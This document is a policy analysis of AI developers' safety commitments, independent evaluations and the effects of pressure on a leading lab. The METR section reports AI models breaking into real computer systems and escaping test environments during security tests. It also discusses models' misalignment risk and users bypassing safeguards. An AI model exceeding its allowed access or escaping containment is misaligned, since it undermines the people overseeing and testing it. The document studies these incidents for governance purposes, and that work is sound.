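Anthropic's main written promise is its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk first published in September 2023. The original version set out levels of AI capability and the protections each level required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place before its models reached the next level. This commitment didn't depend on what competitors did.

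Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that promise. It separates what Anthropic will do whatever other companies do from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer commits to meeting the industry-wide standard on its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that if one developer stopped to improve safety while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

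In exchange, outsiders got more information. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a list of safety goals and publicly grades its own progress toward them. It calls these goals ambitious but says they are not hard commitments.

The timing of the change gives reason for suspicion. On 10 February, two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old policy's threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out a crossing with confidence. Anthropic therefore dropped the unconditional promise just as its models were approaching a level at which the promise might have constrained the company.

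A kinder reading is that Anthropic had learned more about what it could realistically do. If it would never have paused alone, the old promise was misleading, and a weaker promise it might keep is more informative. Outsiders can't tell which reading is right, because both predict the same change at the same time.

Smaller changes show the same pattern. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of others. It reported these lapses itself and judged that they posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying the shorter interval led to rushed work. The policy is now in its ninth version, and five of those versions date from 2026.

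### A promise that depends on a lead

Version 3 replaced the unconditional promise with *competitor-contingent commitments*, safety promises that depend on what rivals do or how far behind they are. These commitments are in Appendix A of the policy. The newest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026.

The most important commitment applies when Anthropic is ahead. If Anthropic has developed a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But this commitment lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

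A second commitment applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for the model's safety. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' precautions, and delay its own work if necessary. The table shows what this leaves out.

| Situation when Anthropic has a highly capable model | What Anthropic promises |
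|---|---|
| No rival is close | To delay until it can make a strong safety case or loses its significant lead |
| Every close rival can make a strong safety case | To match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |
| At least one close rival can't, or Anthropic can't tell | No promise to delay |

The last row looks most like the situation in late 2026, when rivals are close and Anthropic can't see their unreleased models or check most of their precautions. Anthropic accepts that it often won't know which situation it is in. Both of its promises to delay require strong or clear evidence, so neither applies when Anthropic is unsure.

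Much also depends on the meaning of "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include the automation of research. Under the July update, a dramatic speed-up from AI tools doesn't count if other factors hold the overall pace steady. Anthropic says it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement but has found it difficult to define.

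Anthropic decides when its models have crossed the threshold and whether its lead is "significant", which the policy doesn't define. Its chief executive and the official responsible for the policy make the final decisions on risk. If they justify going ahead mainly by citing the danger from other companies' AI, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps to choose the board.

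The policy leaves Anthropic free to pause in other circumstances and says the company "would strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic can therefore be more careful than Appendix A requires, but outsiders can't hold it to a pause that it only promised to consider.

### The equivalent clauses at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a different escape clause. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system that has dangerous capabilities but lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and announce the change. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

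OpenAI's clause applies after a rival's careless release, while Anthropic's main promise depends on how far behind its rivals are. The clause also requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's, but those could be very weak. OpenAI makes no special promise to delay when it has a long lead.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, came closer to Anthropic's original promise. If a model reached a warning threshold before protections were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or add further checks. In February 2025 the company added that its use of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. One of the Index's reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind has since effectively voided its pause commitments.

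Meta has also weakened its pause commitments, according to the Future of Life Institute. xAI's safety framework doesn't specify who can stop a model. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have published no framework, but they are subject to binding Chinese regulation, so the lack of a voluntary policy doesn't mean they are unrestrained.

Outsiders can also compare who has the authority to stop a dangerous model at each company. At Anthropic, executives decide unless the extra check applies. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. The Index's reviewers couldn't identify any body inside Google DeepMind that could halt a model independently of the executives. So caution at all three companies depends largely on a few leaders.

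### What weakening the leader would do to its promise

Anthropic has promised to delay if it is well ahead when it builds a highly capable model. If a lawsuit or boycott let its rivals catch up, the promise would no longer apply, and any delay would depend on Anthropic's goodwill at the point where a delay could do the most good. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has made an equivalent promise, so neither would be obliged to delay instead.

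How much this would reduce safety depends on how likely Anthropic is to have a clear lead at that point, and how likely it would then be to keep its promise. Suppose an outsider guesses 40% for the first and 50% for the second. The promise would then produce a delay in 20% of cases. If a setback cut the chance of a clear lead to 10%, the chance of a delay would fall to 5%, a loss of 15 percentage points. The loss would be smaller for an outsider who distrusts Anthropic. If they think it has only a 10% chance of keeping its promise, the same setback would lower the chance of a delay by just 3 points.

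Anthropic has no significant lead over its American rivals today, so weakening it would remove very little obligation to delay. The clause also gives anyone considering an attack a reason to find out which rival is closest. If a single careless competitor were the only reason Anthropic had no duty to delay, slowing that competitor would do more good than slowing Anthropic.

Better information about rivals could have the same effect without slowing anyone. If trustworthy inspectors confirmed that OpenAI and Google could make strong safety cases, Anthropic would have to match them. Without that information, each company can point to its doubts about the others and, like the firms in Choi and colleagues' release model, rush because it expects its rivals to rush.

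### Acts that cost something

The largest recent sacrifice is the training delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, put the delay at six weeks or more. Anthropic could lose first place in that time if its rivals, which are close behind, do not pause too.

Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security and monitoring, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These transfers are harder to fake than a statement, because hundreds of employees would know if they hadn't happened. The people who move also can no longer work on making models stronger.

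Some of the company's precautions slow research, not just sales. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted Amodei as saying that Anthropic had also delayed the full internal use of a frontier model while it improved monitoring. That limited how much the model could help to build its successor. (Johnson describes the six weeks as a delay to a release, while Nolan describes a delay to training. Outsiders can't settle even this from the news coverage alone.)

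It is less clear how much Anthropic sacrificed. Its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. If investors had expected the delay to do serious commercial damage, the price should have fallen. They may have thought that six weeks was too short to matter, or that a reputation for safety was worth more than the lost time. If caution is profitable, it is weaker evidence of what a company would do when caution is unprofitable. But that would also be good news, because even companies that care only about money would have a reason to be careful.

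Anthropic had earlier lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its models. The refusal cost it revenue, but the dispute was over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would give up speed to avoid losing control of an AI.

The other companies should face the same test. OpenAI's statement that new safety requirements could slow its releases is weaker evidence of caution than a delay that has begun. The late arrival of Google's flagship model shows caution only if Google delayed it for safety reasons. Outsiders have less evidence about both companies than about Anthropic, possibly because OpenAI and Google have sacrificed less or because they announce less.

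### What inspectors have found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, has published several reviews of Anthropic. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July. They worked only from the internal version of the August Risk Report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but made no redactions.

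Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

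This verdict is reassuring about July 2026 but worrying about later models. If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, that safety will disappear as they improve, unless Anthropic's precautions improve too.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. This criticism is a reason to trust METR when it agrees with Anthropic.

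In November, METR published two more reviews after getting much greater access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. So an informed outsider can disagree with a company about whether its models have reached the point where its own policy calls for more care.

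The other review shows how much a company can still withhold. METR could share its overall conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the information could accelerate other developers, is plausible but also convenient. The public can't check this evidence, so it has to trust METR's judgement. METR did publish a list of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

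Inspection can also turn up problems a company has missed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake had left them connected to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a fourth incident, which the company's first search had missed. Staff came across the records of it in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

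Johnson reported that, like Anthropic's models, models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies had escaped test environments over the summer. Counting known incidents would be a poor way to compare the companies, because it would penalise those that search hardest and disclose most.

### Inspectors inside the companies

Since October 2026, six METR staff have had access to Anthropic similar to that of its employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It has also brought in SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

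OpenAI followed in mid-November. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

These arrangements make it possible to compare the two companies from the inside, especially because METR works at both. If METR asked both companies the same questions and published the answers in the same form, outsiders could learn more than they can from the companies' policies. The arrangements are too new to have produced such a comparison, and neither company has to continue them.

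In the one broader trial so far, reported in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents that they use internally. xAI and the Chinese developers, which outsiders know least about, did not take part, so the best source of evidence does not cover them.

Even good inspectors can't observe how a company will handle a future conflict between safety and speed. But they can observe how it handles smaller conflicts, such as whether managers postpone a launch when the safety team asks for another week. A pattern of such decisions would be better evidence of caution than a risk rating.

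### What employees reveal

Employees see these conflicts every day, but outsiders usually hear from them only when something has gone wrong. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

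The three reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the researchers had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, they said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is true without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company can have good reasons to protect secrets even from a friendly evaluator. But the dismissals could make inspection less reliable in either case. If employees think they might lose their jobs for talking to an inspector in the wrong way, they will say less, and OpenAI will look safer than it is.

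Other companies besides OpenAI have doubtful records on dissent. The Future of Life Institute reports complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind and a case of retaliation at Alibaba Cloud, and its reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from disparaging the company. Anthropic has a policy against using such agreements to stop people raising safety concerns, but several of its safety researchers have left in protest. Nolan reported that one of them, Jacob Coxon, spoke at a demonstration outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

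An employee who resigns gives up pay and often shares, but resignations are still hard to use for comparing companies. A developer that has never had a safety researcher resign may have hired none, and a developer that hires many people who fear catastrophe has more of them who could leave.

The fears about unreleased models that Mills reported came from people at both Anthropic and OpenAI, though some of them thought the problem was fixable. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. The report is a good reason to worry about both companies, but it doesn't help much in judging which is worse. It also isn't evidence in Google's favour, since Google's employees may have similar fears that no journalist has reported.

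### How the companies compare

The July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index is the broadest recent attempt to judge developers by the same tests. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, and Robert Trager, who co-wrote several of the race models, graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged their grades.

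The table leaves out the French company Mistral, which came last. On the Index's scale, a C is worth 2 points, a D 1 and an F 0. The last two columns are averages of the published letter grades, so they are approximate. "Other areas" are current harms, governance and information sharing.

| Developer | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Average of these three | Average of other areas |
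|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | D | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | F | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | F | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points overall, about one step on the scale, such as from a C+ to a B-. Most of that lead comes from areas less related to catastrophe. The two companies are only about 0.1 apart in risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety, but nearly 0.8 apart in the other three areas.

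That split is imperfect because the governance grade partly reflects whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, which bears directly on caution. Adding governance to the first three areas widens Anthropic's advantage over OpenAI to about 0.35. But three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so the grade is only partly about what the company would do with a dangerous model.

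The gap between the top three companies and the rest is much larger. Google DeepMind scores nearly 0.8 higher than Meta in the three areas most closely related to catastrophe, and it leads xAI and the Chinese developers by more. The order among the lower-ranked companies depends on which areas are counted. xAI ranks below Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai overall, but above both in those three areas.

The Index suggests that OpenAI or Google would be a slightly worse leader than Anthropic, but the margin is small enough that it could be an accident of grading. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed. Its report also gives OpenAI a C in one place and a C+ in another for the same score. There is much stronger evidence that safety would decline if xAI, Meta or a Chinese developer took the lead.

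A more serious weakness is that the grades reward disclosure. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public information, can't verify what companies tell it, and says it is difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor safety. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey, which xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not. A careful developer would get low grades if it were secretive, while a reckless one could do quite well by disclosing a lot. None of the indicators directly measures how much speed a developer would give up for safety.

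The reviewers found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy" for existential safety. The evidence they reviewed stops on 3 June 2026, before the summer's escapes, METR's work inside the companies, OpenAI's dismissals and Anthropic's training delay.

Direct tests of the models don't depend on what companies disclose, but they measure something narrower. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four companies' safeguards against catastrophic misuse under identical conditions, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's held while Google's and xAI's failed. This result separates Google from Anthropic and OpenAI more clearly than the Index does. However, the tests concern what users can do with a released model, and a company could be good at preventing misuse and still lose control of its own AI.

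In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with a relatively strong safety culture but still considers it inadequate. In his view, a developer can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough. If he is right about Anthropic, there is reason to want it to slow down, but also reason not to let another developer take its place.

The comparison is weakest for the race between countries, because the Index doesn't grade Moonshot AI. Moonshot had the highest-scoring Chinese model in late October 2026, which makes it a natural candidate to lead if all the American companies stopped.

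## Which measures could slow a leader, and whom else would they affect?

Someone might decide that the leader should slow down, despite the poor evidence about its caution. Most measures that could slow it also have other effects, such as sending its customers to a rival or driving away its safety researchers. The table compares the measures on five points. It assumes an American developer, and most of the answers are judgements rather than measurements.

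| Measure | How much it slows the leader | Does it cut safety work first? | What rivals gain | Can anyone reverse it? | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to work there | Little, unless key researchers refuse | Often | Staff | Partly | Yes |
| Boycott by customers | Little so far | Possibly, if managers protect products | Customers | Yes | Generally |
| Boycott by investors | Little while other investors are keen | Possibly | Money | Yes | Generally |
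| Lawsuit | Anything from nothing to a great deal | Depends on the remedy | Customers, if the leader loses | By appeal or settlement | Yes |
| Rule for the largest developer only | Depends on the rule | No, if it requires safety work | Time | Yes, slowly | Usually, if it names no company |
| Exclusion from government contracts | Little so far | No clear sign | Contracts | Partly | Courts disagree |
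| Limit on chips | A lot, if strict | Possibly | Chips | Mostly | With legal authority |
| Publication that helps rivals | Not at all | No | Knowledge | No | Yes, unless it reveals secrets |
| Sabotage by a state | Possibly a lot | Could damage both | Time | No | No |

### Staff, customers and investors

A leading developer can usually replace an engineer who turns down a job, so one refusal only delays the hire and may leave the developer with someone less skilled. The few people who know how to run the largest training runs are much harder to replace. But rivals want them too, and if they join the runner-up, it gains the expertise the leader loses. Someone who wants to slow the whole field would do better to leave AI development altogether.

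The people most likely to refuse to work for a leading developer are those who worry most about safety, and many of them would have worked on it. Suppose a company has 900 researchers making its models more capable and 100 making them safer. If a campaign persuades 3% of the first group and 30% of the second to leave, the company loses 27 capability researchers, which would barely affect it, and 30 safety researchers. A campaign aimed only at capability researchers would avoid this, but they are the least likely to agree with it.

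OpenAI has faced the best-known consumer boycott of 2026. By the organisers' own count, 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT by June (Everything-PR News, *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations*, 2026). *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) describes concerns about the company's power, influence and ambitions. The organisers object mainly to political money. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* attacks a fund that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and others set up to fight AI regulation. Fear of catastrophe was therefore not the main motive, although people who fear one have their own reasons to dislike such a fund.

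Even if all 700,000 people who pledged had been paying $20 a month and had kept their promise, OpenAI would have lost only $168 million a year. That is less than 0.4% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in May, which was $47 billion according to Fortune. Many of those who pledged probably paid nothing, and OpenAI saves computing power when a free user leaves. QuitGPT says it inspired millions of people to delete ChatGPT, but there seems to be no public measurement of any effect on OpenAI's revenue or research.

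People who give up one chatbot often take up another, so a consumer boycott can just move money from one leading developer to another. An investor boycott is similarly weak while other investors are eager to buy. Once a company's shares trade publicly, as Anthropic's now do, an investor who sells them takes no money out of the company. But a much lower share price would make it more expensive for the company to raise money and to pay staff in shares.

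### Lawsuits by a commercial rival

Elon Musk and his company xAI, which competes with OpenAI, have recently brought three lawsuits against OpenAI. The largest sought $150 billion over OpenAI's shift away from its original structure, and a jury rejected it in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). In June a federal judge dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had stolen its trade secrets, because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take them (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026). The third suit also named Apple, which has since settled. In September the judge in that case refused to let OpenAI see the settlement terms (AppleInsider, *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI*, 2026).

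None of these suits visibly slowed OpenAI, but $150 billion in damages could have slowed it a great deal. Musk has talked about AI risk for years, and the largest suit concerned OpenAI's founding purpose. But xAI, whose safety grades are much worse than OpenAI's, would have gained the most commercially. The trade-secrets case was an ordinary business dispute.

A lawsuit can also make a company less open, even if it fails. The company's lawyers may advise staff to write less about the dangers they see, because a court could order the company to hand over those records. That would make it harder for inspectors and the company's own managers to find out what is going wrong.

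### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

The harshest measure against a leading developer in 2026 came from the American government, which was not trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Department signed an agreement with Anthropic in July 2025 worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

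On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. His department also formally designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems.

Soon after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, more than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Its executives expected to lose more than $150 million a year in Defense Department business almost at once (The Standard, *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*). By mid-June, the department said it had moved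 at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models (Roytburg 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*).

Anthropic grew quickly anyway. The expected $150 million was about 0.3% of its annual revenue rate in May. LightSource noted that Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most popular free app in Apple's American store a day after the dispute broke out, so the dispute may have won Anthropic customers. Anthropic also launched Mythos Preview less than six weeks after the ban, so there is no sign that its research slowed.

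The full ban could have done much more damage, because Hegseth's announcement, taken literally, might have covered Amazon and Google, which sell to the military and also supply Anthropic with computing power. But a judge suspended the government's measures on 26 March, so their longer-term effects are unknown.

OpenAI gained most directly, announcing its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Hegseth had already told Anthropic that the department could choose from many other suppliers "that have never raised" such concerns. The episode showed other developers that refusing a customer on principle can be expensive. In a court brief, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions could discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse.

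The courts haven't settled whether any of this was lawful. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The court noted that Anthropic can't access or change a model once the military has installed it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing military work.

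National security gives a government unusual freedom here. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, saying Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

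Even if Anthropic wins in court, it may not recover all the business it lost. The California judge's order in March let the Defense Department keep choosing other suppliers, and the department has little reason to move its work back to Anthropic.

### The order that took two models offline

The government's second move against Anthropic in 2026 did have a security motive. On 12 June, days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't easily sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Its older models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose.

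The concern was that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it find weaknesses in software. Press reports said that Amazon's researchers had found the problem and reported it to the White House. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, but it also sells competing models. Analysts told Roytburg that Amazon might have been genuinely alarmed, or might not have minded seeing the leader set back. Anthropic called the flaw minor and said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same weaknesses without any trick. If so, the order restricted one company for a danger that its rivals' models also posed.

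The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees as well as its customers. It therefore hindered research as well as sales, because researchers work more slowly without the best model. It also took a useful tool away from people who defend computer systems, as dozens of security executives complained in an open letter.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic added more safeguards, as the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported. This makes the June order the clearest recent case in which pressure on a leading developer produced more safety work and then ended. David Linthicum, a technology analyst, thought the order might also make OpenAI hesitate before releasing its next model. But a developer that fears such an order could just as easily keep its best models for internal use, which would not slow research.

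### Rules, chips and published research

A government could also write a rule that binds only the largest developer, usually by setting a threshold such as a level of computing power. But if the runner-up is three weeks behind, it may cross the threshold three weeks later, so a rule meant for the leader would soon bind its competitors too. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which includes all the leading companies. A law that named one company would handicap it more, but would invite a challenge under the US Constitution's ban on laws that punish a particular party without trial.

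One advantage of such a rule over a boycott or a blacklist is that lawmakers can choose what the leader has to do. A company that must test a model for two months before using it internally will probably need more safety staff, whereas losing two months' revenue may force it to cut them.

Limits on chips would slow a developer more reliably than most other measures, because training and running large models takes so many of them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but those limits are meant to protect the American lead. To slow the leading company, the government would have to cap the computing power that company could buy or use.

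The effect of capping the leader's computing power would depend on what happened to the spare chips. Suppose the leader has 100 units and the runner-up has 80. If the government takes 20 from the leader and leaves them idle, both have 80. If the runner-up buys them, it has 100, the leader has 80, and the industry's total is unchanged. A cap could also hurt safety research, which needs computing power too. Regulators could exempt that research, but many experiments advance both safety and capabilities, and the company would have an incentive to label them as safety work.

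Publishing research that helps the runner-up shortens the lead without delaying the leader. It could also bring the first dangerous system sooner, because the leader can read the research too. The publisher can't withdraw the research once others have it. Leaking the leader's own methods would probably also be illegal. This measure makes sense mainly to someone who fears concentrated power more than rapid AI development.

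### Pressure works best on companies that listen

Suppose a careful developer and a reckless one are equally advanced, and campaigners ask both to delay their next model by three months. Only the careful one agrees, so the reckless one takes the lead and the world gains no time. This is a *selection problem*, because pressure that relies on companies' willingness to listen slows only the careful ones.

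Some advocates of regulation have made a similar argument about safety standards. When researchers show that another precaution is necessary, careful companies adopt it and slow down, while reckless ones carry on. The company that gets ahead then attracts more investment and uses its better models to speed up its research, so the gap grows. If this is right, more safety research without enforcement could leave a more reckless company in the lead.

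Companies adopt precautions unevenly, as FAR.AI's tests of misuse safeguards showed. It is less clear that precautions make a company fall behind, since Anthropic has both the best safety grades and some of the strongest models. Its current training delay is a better test because it directly loses the company time, but the delay has only just begun. Of these claims, the idea that leaders pull further ahead fits recent experience worst, since the lead has changed often, though it may fit better once AI does most of the research.

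The argument also leaves out research that makes precautions less burdensome. Even a reckless company will use a safety method that adds little burden or improves its product, and training on human feedback spread across the industry because it did both. So the argument is fairly convincing for burdensome standards, such as long tests before internal use, but much weaker for safety research in general.

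Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 also complicates the selection problem. It refused the Pentagon's demand even though it expected to lose billions of dollars, but it added safeguards when the Commerce Department objected to its models. Careful companies may resist demands they think are wrong, and even reckless ones may respond to lost revenue and have to obey court orders. The selection problem is therefore worst for moral appeals, resignations and requests for a voluntary pause, smaller for measures with legal force, and smallest when a law also binds rivals.

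### Sabotage by states

No court can make the leading country slow down, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that its rivals can deter it. If one country tried to build AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals would have strong reasons to sabotage the project before it succeeded, through covert interference, cyberattacks or physical attacks on data centres. Since every country would expect this, none should try. The paper calls this arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and says it already describes the position of the great powers.

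The threat is meant to deter rivals so that nobody has to carry it out. To make deterrence more stable, the three propose that countries agree on which responses would follow which provocations, build data centres away from cities and let rivals verify what happens inside the centres.

A model from the research organisation RAND gives a gloomier result. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, treats the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly although both would gain from cooperating. In an illustration with invented numbers, each country gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Whatever the other side chooses, a country gets 1 more by sabotaging, so both do it and get 1 instead of 3.

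In Root's model, countries sabotage each other, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors hope they will only threaten to. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a first strike, and each makes the contest less stable. The result for repeated play is discouraging because repetition often helps players cooperate in games of this kind. The outlook improves when Root includes the growing risk of misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI, because both countries then benefit from working together to prevent proliferation.

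Critics of deterrence by sabotage doubt that a country could tell when a rival had begun a bid for dominance. An important advance in AI might be a new training method on computers that were already running, which would be easier to hide than a nuclear test. American companies can't see each other's unreleased models, and a foreign intelligence service might do little better. There is also no agreed point at which ordinary progress becomes a bid for dominance, so a country could attack a harmless project or act too late.

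Sabotage may not delay a project for long either. The victim could restore its models from copies, spread its computers over more sites and guard them better. Deterrence by sabotage also requires a country to strike first, on uncertain evidence, at a rival that may have nuclear weapons, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Supporters of sabotage can answer that large data centres are hard to hide or protect, and that a delay of a few months might be enough to start negotiations.

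For someone worried mainly about loss of control, sabotage's effect on secrecy may matter most. A government that expects sabotage will hide its most advanced projects and restrict access to them, and outside inspectors could be the first people it shuts out.

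## What happened when earlier technology leaders were challenged?

Some past attempts to check technology leaders are well documented. Four come from the recent history of AI, two from the race for the atomic bomb and one from the chip industry. Several consisted only of helping a rival, so they don't strictly count as weakening the leader.

### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

In 2015 Google led the field, partly because it had bought the London company DeepMind the year before. That May, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reprints the email, which became public through litigation.

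OpenAI's founders worried at least as much about Google's power as about its carelessness. Musk wrote in February 2016 that Google's DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy" and that its victory would be very bad news. Two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, shared his fear that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship". According to Brockman, Musk also regarded the safety work at some other institutions as a fig leaf. But the founders' emails contain little about which precautions DeepMind took.

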